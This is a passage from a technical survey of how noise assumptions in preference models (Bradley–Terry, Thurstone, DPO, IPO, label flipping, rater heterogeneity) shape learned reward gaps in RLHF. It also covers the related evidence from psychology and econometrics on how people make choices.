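Any finite estimate must depend on something besides the votes. One common method is to add imaginary votes to both sides. Adding one vote to each makes the tally 21 to 1, for a logistic gap of 3.0, while adding half a vote to each makes it 20.5 to 0.5, for a gap of 3.7. The 20 labels give no reason to prefer either number. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) similarly restrains a reward model by penalizing departures from a prior distribution over preference probabilities. It proves that the best fit then stays finite,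 but how large the gap can get depends partly on the prior.

When raters nearly always agree on a pair, extra labels improve the estimate of its gap slowly. A label's Fisher information is the amount it adds to the precision (one over the variance) of the estimated gap. For the logistic link this equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of agreement. It is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.0177 at a gap of 4, so the lopsided pair needs about fourteen times as many labels for the same precision. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.06 for an evenly matched pair and 0.24 for a pair at a gap of 4.

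### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite learned gap would make the KL penalty ineffective in both standard RLHF and DPO. If raters always prefer the first of two answers, the Bradley–Terry gap is infinite, and dividing it by any finite penalty weight λ leaves it infinite. The optimal policy then never gives the second answer, however heavily the developer penalizes divergence.

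Small samples of raters are often unanimous, even if truly unanimous preferences are rare. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair of answers where 80% of people prefer the first. Three raters would all agree about half the time, and in a dataset with only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

In small experiments with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair, answer a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO converged to giving answer a every time at every penalty tested. In another dataset, an answer that had never won a comparison ended with a probability of zero.

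Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. An answer's reward becomes its chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor, which cannot exceed 1. If two answers start out equally likely and every rater prefers the first, the optimal policy gives the first answer with probability σ(0.5 / λ), which is 62% at λ = 1 and 99.3% at λ = 0.1. So the penalty again keeps the policy from giving only the first answer.

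Because IPO bounds the reward, it barely distinguishes a rare upset from a very rare one. In the same two-answer setting with λ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 134 if raters agree 99% of the time and by 148 if they agree 99.99% of the time. Azar and colleagues regard the Bradley–Terry model's emphasis on small changes near 100% as potentially undesirable. They are probably right about choices between two acceptable styles. But when an answer is harmful enough to be rejected almost every time, the developer may want the reward to reflect the difference between 1 upset in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

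The gap becomes infinite only at the end point of training, which real training runs do not reach. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this, observing that reward models in practice underfit unanimous labels, that developers regularize these models, and that early stopping also helps. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks the protection that underfitting one provides.

Fitting one reward model to many pairs can also limit the scale of its rewards, because similar answers may have conflicting labels that the model cannot all fit. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, however, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss, and the gaps between rewards grow without limit. The argument is therefore strongest for models large enough to memorize their labels, and for kinds of answers that lose every comparison in the dataset.

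These restraints keep the gap finite, but they also determine its size. For a single unanimous pair with a logistic loss and a penalty of c/2 times the square of the gap, the gap settles at 3.4 if c is 0.01 and at 5.2 if c is 0.001. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adjusted a penalty on the reward model's weights to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. That rule is sensible for avoiding overfitting, but it has no particular connection to how much worse the rejected behavior was.

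Early stopping has a similar effect. Kruzhilov models training on a pair as stalling once the slope of the loss falls below a tolerance τ, which gives a final reward gap, in units of the assumed noise scale, of

ln(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

From DPO runs on a four-billion-parameter model, he estimates τ at about 0.0006. With the same unanimous labels, the gap would then stall at 2.8 (equivalent to 94% agreement) for β = 0.01 and at 5.1 (99.4%) for β = 0.1. The formula is an idealized ceiling for one pair, and measured gaps generally stay below it, but the runs show training limits overriding the nominal penalty. Divergence from the starting policy peaked at 0.83 per token with β = 0.002, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the policy hardly moved at the smallest setting, even though a smaller β should let it move further.

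So the reply to Azar and colleagues successfully rebuts the claim that gaps become infinite, but the developer's gaps then depend on the learning rate, the stopping point and the penalty on the weights. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* more realistically analyzes noisy labels after a finite number of training steps, for a family of methods that includes DPO and IPO.

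### Lapses and flipped labels

All the links so far assume that upsets become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. A rater who misreads the question or clicks the wrong button can choose the worse answer however bad it is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater chose at random, on the ground that people have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero for extreme differences. The link becomes

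P(1 beats 2) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap),

which levels off at 95%, because half of the random choices happen to be correct. A 10% lapse rate is thus equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels.

Developers commonly use an assumed flip rate in two ways, which move the gap in opposite directions. For a pair with 90% observed agreement and no correction, the best-fitting logistic gap is the log-odds of the observed rate, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states this relationship in general form.

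- **Label smoothing** replaces each label with a mixture that gives 95% weight to the recorded choice and 5% to the opposite one. The effective agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, and the gap shrinks to 1.82.
- **Modeling the flips** treats the 90% as the result of flipping 5% of the labels at random. The agreement before flipping must have been (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 94.4%, and the gap rises to 2.83.

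Smoothing adds disagreement to labels that already contain the flips, whereas modeling the flips corrects for them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the loss that models the flips. Minimizing the bound gives a different answer from minimizing the loss itself. The paper proposes a third loss, whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. For this pair, it also gives 2.83.

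| Observed agreement | No correction | Smoothing, 5% | Modeling flips, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.15 | 4.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.94 | infinite |

If raters really do flip labels at the assumed rate, modeling the flips recovers the correct gap and smoothing does not. As the bottom row shows, smoothing can still be useful as regularization because it keeps the gap finite on unanimous pairs, even though it describes rater error incorrectly. The unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, puts a negative weight on the opposite label of a unanimous pair, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap widens. When they deliberately flipped labels in datasets of film reviews and chatbot conversations, policies trained with the unbiased loss still did better than those trained with plain DPO or smoothing. Those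 flips matched the method's assumption, which real rater errors might not.

Modeling flips also requires an accurate flip rate when observed agreement is near the ceiling. At 94% observed agreement, an assumed flip rate of 4% gives a reward gap of 3.8, while 5.5% gives 5.2. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their proofs and tune it on held-out data in practice.

Published noise rates are poor estimates of the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference data, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. The link function already accounts for disagreement over close pairs. If 75% of raters prefer an answer simply because the two are close, the logistic gap is 1.10. A developer who corrected the same data for a 20% flip rate would get 2.40, because the correction would count the ambiguity a second time.

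Ignoring lapses causes the opposite error, which is largest for the worst answers. If raters choose at random 10% of the time, observed agreement cannot exceed 95%, so a standard Bradley–Terry fit to direct comparisons cannot give a gap above ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose a good answer leads a poor one by 4 and a disastrous one by 12. The fitted gaps would be 2.65 and 2.94, which shrinks the difference between the poor and disastrous answers from 8 to 0.30. With λ = 1, the optimal policy would then favor the poor answer over the disastrous one by a factor of only 1.3, instead of about 3,000.

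The result also depends on which pairs the raters saw. If they compared the good answer with the poor one and the poor one with the disastrous one, the fitted gaps would be 2.65 and 2.94, putting the good answer 5.59 above the disastrous one. If they compared those two directly, the fitted gap would be only 2.94. A developer can check for a ceiling on agreement by collecting repeated labels on pairs where the better answer is obvious, much as psychologists estimate lapse rates from easy trials. If agreement levels off at 95% however much the answers differ in quality, the remaining 5% reflects the raters' attention rather than the answers.

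## Mathematical results: noise that differs between prompts, answers and raters

All the models so far, including those with lapses, apply the same noise to every comparison. Real raters are probably surer about some prompts than others. They disagree about only some answers, and some raters are more careful than others. Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its spread varies like this. Kallus's result for unknown links does not cover heteroscedastic noise in general, because it requires the same link for every comparison. The harm from this noise depends on what it varies with.

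### Noise that differs between prompts

Let the noise scale be s(x) on prompt x, the same for every answer to that prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley–Terry model for this case as

P(1 beats 2) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / s(x)).

The standard model sets the noise scale to 1 everywhere. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any reward to any answer matches the agreement rate on every pair. As with constant noise, each learned gap equals the true gap divided by the noise scale, now s(x). Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(true gap / (λ × s(x))).

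The policy therefore behaves as if each prompt had its own penalty, λ × s(x). It moves furthest on the prompts where raters agree most, which are not necessarily the ones where the answers differ most in value.

Suppose one prompt asks for a formatted list. Raters can easily tell which answer is tidier, but the difference hardly matters. Another prompt asks about a drug interaction, and one answer is much safer, but most raters are poor at judging which. With λ = 0.5, the numbers might look like this.

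| | Formatting | Drug interaction |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 3 |
| Noise scale | 0.5 | 3 |
| Agreement | 88% | 73% |
| Learned gap | 2 | 1 |
| Change in odds, learned reward | × 55 | × 7.4 |
| Change in odds, true reward | × 7.4 | × 403 |

If the two prompts are equally common and all the answers start out equally likely, training on the learned reward raises the average true reward by 0.81. Training on the true reward would raise it by 0.92 with the same total divergence (at λ of about 0.57). The loss is moderate because the policy still moves in the right direction on both prompts. Within a prompt, dividing by s(x) preserves the ranking of the answers and the relative sizes of their gaps, so generating several answers and keeping the best one would be unaffected. Real reward models share their weights across prompts, so they may be unable to follow every change in s(x). The learned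 gaps would then fall somewhere between the extremes.

Comparisons alone cannot reveal the distortion. Khorasani and colleagues point out that when noise differs between prompts, comparisons leave a separate unit of reward undetermined for every prompt, instead of one for the whole dataset.

Some datasets record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer, and this can supply the missing units. Khorasani and colleagues turn each level of strength into a margin m, measured in units of reward. One version of their model gives each comparison the score (gap − m) / s(x). They prove that these scores determine s(x) unless the margins can be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each answer.

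For example, suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These are the differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so changing the rewards can offset the margins, and s(x) can't be determined. If the margin for A over C is 3, no three numbers have the required differences. Adding the scores for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves (3 − 1 − 1) / s(x), which gives s(x).

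The theorem assumes that the scores are known, but a dataset contains only labels. It also needs several comparisons per prompt, and most prompts in the paper's training data have only one distinct pair of answers. In practice, the paper fits one function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and restricts its output to between 0.5 and 2. The paper does not assume that this fitted scale equals the raters' noise, and two of its results show why. In one construction, a prompt whose answers vary more in length gets a larger scale even though the raters do not differ. In another, two prompts with identical data can get different scales. A fitted prompt scale may be useful in training, but it is weak evidence of how noisy the raters were.

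### Noise that differs between answers

In Thurstone's Case III, where each answer has its own dispersion d,

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(d₁² + d₂²)).

In this example, a good answer has a reward of 1 and a dispersion of 0.5, and two worse answers both have a reward of 0. Raters see one as plainly mediocre, so its dispersion is also 0.5. The other is a joke that some raters love and others find offensive, so its dispersion is 3. The table shows what a standard Bradley–Terry model learns when raters compare each worse answer with the good one.

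| Worse answer | True gap | Agreement | Learned gap | Change in odds at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 1 | 92% | 2.46 | × 137 |
| Contested | 1 | 63% | 0.53 | × 2.9 |

The contested answer scores nearly as high as its rival, so the reward does little to steer the policy away from it. If the contested answer were better by the same amount, the model would score it only slightly higher. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives the general reason, which is that a model with a single number per answer can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the numbers.

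One remedy is to let the reward model output a dispersion as well as a mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, did this by training a language model with the Case III formula as its likelihood. But the first proposition in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that comparisons do not determine the zero point or the scale of such a model, just as they do not with constant noise. For example, raters prefer the good answer to the contested one 63% of the time whether the means are 1 and 0 with dispersions of 0.5 and 3, or 10 and 0 with dispersions of 5 and 30.

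Some uses of the learned rewards don't depend on their undetermined scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest choosing answers by a low quantile of the reward distribution, so that disagreement counts against an answer. The 1% quantile, which is the mean minus 2.33 times the dispersion, is −0.16 for the good answer, −1.16 for the mediocre one and −6.98 for the contested one. Multiplying the means and dispersions by 10 multiplies all three quantiles by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

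Even the relative dispersions are hard to learn. Three answers to a prompt provide three agreement rates, but there are four unknowns (two gaps and two ratios between dispersions). Four answers provide six rates for six unknowns, so a developer needs to compare every pair among at least four answers to determine the relative dispersions without data from other prompts. Usually each answer is compared only once, so the model has to infer its dispersion from the labels on similar answers.

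The inference also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, noted that the usual descriptions of Case III and Case V are not unique, and worked out which other patterns of variance and correlation are equivalent to each. Suppose, for example, that three answers have independent errors with a dispersion of 1, as in Case V. The difference between any two errors then has a variance of 2. If the first answer's dispersion rises to 1.73 and its error has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, the variance of its difference from either one is still 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

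The two descriptions predict the same results for every pair and for complete rankings of all three answers, but the first answer is more contested than the others in only one of them. A dispersion fitted to comparisons therefore describes the raters only if their errors on different answers are independent. The errors would not be independent if, for instance, a rater who overrated one answer for its confident tone also overrated its rival for the same reason.

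### Measuring dispersion with two thresholds

The two-threshold judgments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which can fix the unit of reward, avoid both problems. Write q₁ and q₂ for the rates at which an answer clears the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ for Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂). Normal noise gives two equations, r − τ₁ = d × z₁ and r − τ₂ = d × z₂. The paper's second proposition rests on their solution,

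d = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + d × z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, the two worse answers from the earlier example come out as follows.

| Worse answer | Clears −1 | Clears 1 | z₁ − z₂ | Dispersion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 97.7% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contested | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0.67 | 3 | 0 |

The method correctly estimates that the two answers are equally good on average, while the Bradley–Terry model does not. Correlations between answers do not affect the estimate, because the method evaluates one answer at a time.

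The estimate is least precise for contested answers, the ones it is most needed for, because their two rates are close together and the formula divides by a small number. Suppose 20 raters judged the contested answer, and 53% instead of 63% placed it above the low threshold. That error is smaller than one standard error, but it changes the estimated dispersion from 3 to 4.9 and the mean from 0 to −0.63. A model can reduce the problem by pooling similar answers.

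The theorem treats each threshold label as a fresh noisy judgment, but existing datasets lack such labels. The authors instead compute one score per answer, using another reward model or a language model as judge, and check whether it exceeds each threshold. The same answer therefore always gets the same labels. Any dispersion learned from them reflects how scores vary among similar answers, which may have little to do with how much people disagree about one answer.

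### Noise that differs between raters

Raters can also share a single view of quality but differ in how consistently they apply it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow a model from econometrics for this case. Let w stand for what the developer knows about the rater, such as education or expertise. Then

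P(1 beats 2) = σ(c(w) × (r₁ − r₂)).

They call c(w) the scale, as econometricians do. It measures consistency, so it equals one over the noise scale. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that

c(w) = ψ₀(w) + γ · ψ(w),

where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions and γ contains the weights to be learned.

The identification condition is that ψ₀ must not be zero for every rater. Suppose novices prefer the better answer 73% of the time and experts 88% of the time, or log-odds of 1 and 2. If ψ₀ were zero, the consistencies could be 1 and 2 with a reward gap of 1, or 10 and 20 with a gap of 0.1. Let ψ₀ equal 1 for everyone, and ψ equal 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The novices' consistency is then 1 by assumption, so the gap must be 1 and the experts' consistency 2. The condition thus makes the novices' noise the unit of reward. If the developer had set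 ψ₀ to 2, the same labels would have given a gap of 0.5.

The condition alone is not quite enough to fix the scale. If ψ included a constant for all raters too, the fitted weights could cancel or enlarge ψ₀, and the scale would again be undetermined. The paper's convergence theorem also assumes a limit on how strongly the reward weights and rater weights interact, which should exclude such cases. Fitting is harder than usual because the loss is convex in either set of weights when the other is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. Liu and colleagues alternate between the two sets, and their guarantee requires a starting point near the true weights.

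Models of this type give consistent raters more influence. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a simpler version with one consistency value per rater, in both logistic and normal forms. In the logistic form, when two answers are close, the information one label gives about the gap between them is proportional to the square of the rater's consistency. A label from a rater with a noise scale of 0.5 then gives as much information as 64 labels from a rater with a noise scale of 4.

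A standard reward model ignores who gave each label, so it learns from the average of the raters' curves. Suppose half the labels come from raters with a noise scale of 0.5 and half from raters with a noise scale of 4. The average agreement rate is

½σ(gap / 0.5) + ½σ(gap / 4),

and taking log-odds gives the gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns from direct comparisons.

| True gap | Careful raters | Noisy raters | Average agreement | Learned gap |
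|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 56.2% | 72.1% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 62.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

When the true gap grows fourfold, from 1 to 4, the learned gap only doubles. For small gaps, the careful raters supply most of the signal, and the learned gap grows at 1.125 times the rate of the true gap. For large gaps, the careful raters are unanimous, so nearly all choices of the worse answer come from the noisy raters, and the learned gap grows at a quarter of the rate of the true gap. The mixture does not follow the logistic link, even though each group follows it exactly. The learned gaps also don't add up, since four steps of 1 total 3.81 but a direct comparison across the same distance gives 1.86.

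Noise that differs only between raters is easier for developers to handle than noise that varies by prompt or answer. If raters share one reward and receive comparisons at random, the averaged curve is a link that applies to every comparison. Kallus's conditions can then hold, and methods that learn the link from data can in principle correct the bend without knowing who the raters were. This no longer works if the assignment is not random. For example, if experts label the medical prompts and novices label the rest, the noise varies by prompt.

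### Noise and disagreement

Scale models assume that raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they choose it. Suppose 70% of labels favor the first of two answers. Every rater might choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of raters might always choose it and the others never would. Both cases produce the same data if each rater gives only one label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) covers both by treating the overall rate as an average of individual raters' probabilities.

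Repeated labels can distinguish noise from stable disagreement. With a 70/30 split, two labels from different raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) under either explanation. Two labels from the same rater also agree 58% of the time if the split is noise, but they always agree if it is stable disagreement. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video, one annotator judged 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time on average. A constant slip rate of 5.4% would explain the 89.7%, and two people with that slip rate and identical tastes would agree equally often. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to be about taste. The evidence is thin, however, since only one person repeated the task and may have remembered some earlier choices.

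Disagreement between raters can produce a cycle of preferences, which differences in consistency alone cannot. If three equally large groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses a cycle with these rates as its example, and no single reward can reproduce it. Raters who share one reward and have positive consistency are all more likely to choose the answer with the higher reward in each pair, so they cannot generate a cycle.

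Liu and colleagues also allow c(w) to be negative, to describe raters who tend to choose the worse answer. This is reasonable for spam or sabotage. But if two communities sincerely prefer opposite answers, the model can fit them equally well by giving one of them a negative c(w), treating it as adversarial, and the choice of ψ₀ may determine which one. Before fitting a scale model, a developer should check that groups of raters differ in how often they agree with the majority rather than in which answers they favor.

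When raters disagree, the developer has to decide what a single reward should represent. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for the average of the raters' rewards. Each rater's reward has an arbitrary zero point, and Shirali and colleagues show that only weighted sums of the rewards rank answers the same way wherever those zero points are set. Equal weights, which give the average, are then the natural choice.

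Anonymous comparisons do not determine this average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people value a new option at 1 relative to the old one, and the other 30% value it at −10. The average value is −2.3, but about 51.2% of choices favor the new option, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward of 0.05. Replacing −10 with −1,000 hardly changes the choices. A population in which everyone values the new option at 0.05 would produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters make no errors, no algorithm can always recover even the ranking by average reward from such data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous link.

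Knowing who gave each label helps, but one person's labels still measure differences in reward only in units of that person's noise scale. The average reward in these papers assumes that everyone has the same noise scale. Someone who chooses very consistently then counts as having strong preferences, even though careful reading could produce the same labels.

### What the standard model learns from people who disagree

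Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the rewards learned by a Bradley–Terry model rank answers by Borda count if the data are unlimited, all pairs are equally common and the model can give any reward to any answer. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating another answer.

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to one answer's reward is proportional to its predicted average win rate minus its observed average win rate. At the best fit the two are equal.
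2. The predicted average win rate of an answer with reward t is the average of σ(t − r) over the rewards r of all the answers. This is the same increasing function of t for every answer.
3. An answer with a higher observed win rate must therefore have a higher learned reward.

The paper illustrates the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to a minority. Comparisons reflect how many users prefer an answer but capture little of how much it matters to them, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

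Borda count and average reward rank answers the same way if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition that rules out odd cases. Noise that differs between answers breaks the same-distribution condition, and the Borda ranking can then be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. This can happen with three answers and normal noise.

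| Answer | Average reward | Dispersion | Average win rate | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 65% | 1.77 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1.94 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 14% | 0 |

A beats B 57% of the time and C 74% of the time, while B beats C 98% of the time. A is the best answer on average and usually beats both of the others, but the model ranks B above A because B beats C more reliably than A does. The uneven noise has changed the order of the rewards, and adjusting λ could not correct that.

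The result also depends on how often the developer samples each answer. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common, DPO favors the second answer over the first. Raising the third answer's share to 4% reverses that preference, even with unlimited data.

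In the same example, with all three answers equally common, doubling the raters' noise scale from 1 to 2 changes the order of the first two answers from wrong to correct. When noise is large compared with the gaps in reward, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and a rater's chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to how much the rater prefers it. Averaging the choices then comes close to averaging the rewards. With little noise, strong and mild preferences both produce near-certain choices, so the information about strength is lost.

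### Recovering the order from majorities

Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of how much weight each rater gets. When reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between compared answers are normally distributed, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rater's probability of choosing the first answer. Raters who are nearly certain of their choices therefore get very little weight. In a scale model, the same certainty would count as reliability and give those raters more influence.

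Their alternative, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with a count of mistakes. It selects the reward that most often ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, regardless of the size of the gap. If any reward can agree with the majority on every pair, the estimator selects such a reward given unlimited data.

The sign estimator recovers the order of the average rewards when disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every pattern of departures from the average, the opposite pattern is equally common. (The paper states this assumption for each answer separately, but its proof requires it for differences between answers.) Departures in the two directions then cancel, so a majority prefers whichever answer has the higher average reward. Normal distributions satisfy the assumption even when their spreads differ. In the example with A, B and C, the sign estimator would rank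 A first. It also works when noise differs between prompts, because the noise scale changes the size of a majority but not which answer has it.

In exchange, the estimator generally recovers only an order, not the size of the gaps, and an order is not enough to determine a KL-penalized policy. If reward is a weighted sum of features and the compared answers differ in sufficiently varied ways, it also recovers the relative sizes of the average weights. Only one overall factor is then missing, and a developer can absorb it into λ or fix a KL budget instead.

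The method's proven error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator. Minimizing the number of mistakes exactly is computationally intractable in general, so training uses a smooth approximation that becomes sharper as it proceeds.

Symmetry is the assumption most likely to fail when the stakes are high. In the population where 70% mildly prefer the new option and 30% strongly oppose it, disagreement is asymmetric, and 51.2% of choices still favor the new option. The sign estimator would follow that majority and make the same mistake as the Bradley–Terry model. Students who need a Pell Grant are likewise a small group with much to gain, outnumbered by a large group with little to lose.

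## Experiments on human choice in psychology and economics

We can work out mathematically what follows from each assumption about noise, but we need evidence from people to know which assumptions are true of them. Psychologists and economists have tested similar assumptions for decades, mostly using tones, consumer products, policy options and other material simpler than chatbot answers.

### Telling a logistic link from a normal one

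In *Discrimination between Alternative Binary Response Models* (1967), Chambers and Cox proposed two tests for choosing between the logistic and normal curves. One tests the logistic curve as the default against the normal curve, and the other reverses the roles. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, reports that the tests needed relatively large samples to have much chance of identifying the right curve. Giles also describes a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who compared five statistical criteria for ranking the two models. None worked well when the outcomes split about evenly. When the split was uneven, two of them worked, but only with samples of at least 1,000.

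A calculation with three answers, A, B and C, shows why the samples must be so large. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the three preference rates are inconsistent under the wrong link. Suppose raters follow the logistic link, and prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time. They then prefer A to C 90% of the time, while the normal link predicts 91.1%. An analyst would need about 11,500 labels on each of the three pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the first two rates are 90%, about 1,400 labels per pair are enough. Lopsided pairs are therefore the most useful for learning the link, even though each label on them adds little to the precision of the estimated reward gap.

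*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) places the logistic and normal links in a single family that also includes links between them. The family is based on a contest in which two players score points at random, each at their own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. With r = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic link, and as r grows it approaches the normal model. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, moving from r = 1 to r = 2 lowers C's chance of beating A only from 1.2% to 0.9%. To tell these two values of r apart, an analyst would have to detect a difference of about three upsets per thousand comparisons of A and C.

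Statisticians often cite a later paper by Stern, *Are All Linear Paired Comparison Models Empirically Equivalent?* (1992), for the view that the choice of link hardly affects the fit. (In a "linear" model, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores.) *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains that the package implements only Bradley–Terry models partly because Thurstone's Case V gives nearly identical estimates.

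*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) calls this view folklore and notes that it concerns errors in predicting choices. The paper finds that two such models can differ significantly in how accurately their parameters can be estimated from the same sort of data. In reward modeling, those parameters are the rewards. A similar fit on the observed pairs is therefore good evidence about further pairs of the same kind, but weak evidence about the size of the reward gap at 99.9% agreement.

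### Two models that loudness judgments did separate

Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Luce's Choice Model and Logistic Thurstone Model*, distinguished between the two models named in the title, not between the logistic and normal versions of Thurstone's model. Two undergraduates listened to one-second tones at eight levels of loudness, half a decibel apart, and pressed one of eight keys to identify each level. In the neutral condition, a correct answer earned 10 points and any error lost 2. In the biased condition, an overestimate lost 9 points and an underestimate only 1, so listeners had reason to guess low. Each listener made about 2,000 judgments in the neutral condition and at least 2,400 in the biased one.

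In the Thurstone models, a tone produces a noisy impression of loudness, and the listener divides the range of impressions into eight regions with seven boundaries. In Luce's choice model, the chance of pressing a key is proportional to the similarity between the tone and that key's level, times a general bias toward that key. The logistic Thurstone model and Luce's model are equivalent with two tones and two keys, but they conflict with three or more.

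The table gives Kornbrot's chi-square statistics, which measure the mismatch between each model and the judgments. A correct model should give a value near the number of degrees of freedom.

| Condition, listener | Luce | Logistic Thurstone | Normal Thurstone | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, first | 56.9 | 36.7 | 40.4 | 30 |
| Neutral, second | 52.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 21 |
| Biased, first | 289.0 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 23 |
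| Biased, second | 245.5 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 20 |

Luce's model fails badly in the biased condition, but the logistic Thurstone model fits well. The failure is therefore not evidence against logistic noise, even though Luce's model coincides with Bradley–Terry for two options. Kornbrot attributed it to there being no natural way to build the order of the tones into Luce's model, and considered the logistic and normal versions of the Thurstone model effectively indistinguishable by experiment.

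The experiment had only two listeners, whom Kornbrot chose because they did best of ten in a training session. They sorted single tones into categories and never compared two, so the closest parallel in AI is a rater who scores answers from 1 to 8. The design is still useful because changing the payoffs turned a modest difference in fit between the models into a very large one. Collecting more judgments under neutral payoffs would have separated the models more slowly.

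### A test for differences in noise

Economists study noise with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose among options described by a few attributes. The fitted coefficient for each attribute equals the weight people put on it divided by their noise scale. If two groups have different coefficients, they may weigh the attributes differently, or one group may choose less consistently.

Swait and Louviere proposed a way to tell these explanations apart in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). Their method works as follows for two datasets and k coefficients.

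1. Fit a separate model to each dataset and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both datasets together with one set of coefficients, but let a single number multiply all the coefficients in the second dataset. Econometricians call this number the relative scale. Its inverse is the ratio of the noise scales.
3. Double the loss of log-likelihood between steps 1 and 2, and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A value too large to be chance means that the groups differ in more than noise.
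4. If the value is small enough, set the relative scale to 1 and fit again. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the analyst concludes that the groups share the same weights but differ in noise.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, applied a test of this kind to 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile. The survey showed respondents seven possible reasons not to monitor fishing areas, four at a time, and they picked the most and least important reason in each set. The choices of the most important reason formed one dataset and the choices of the least important formed the other, so both came from the same people.

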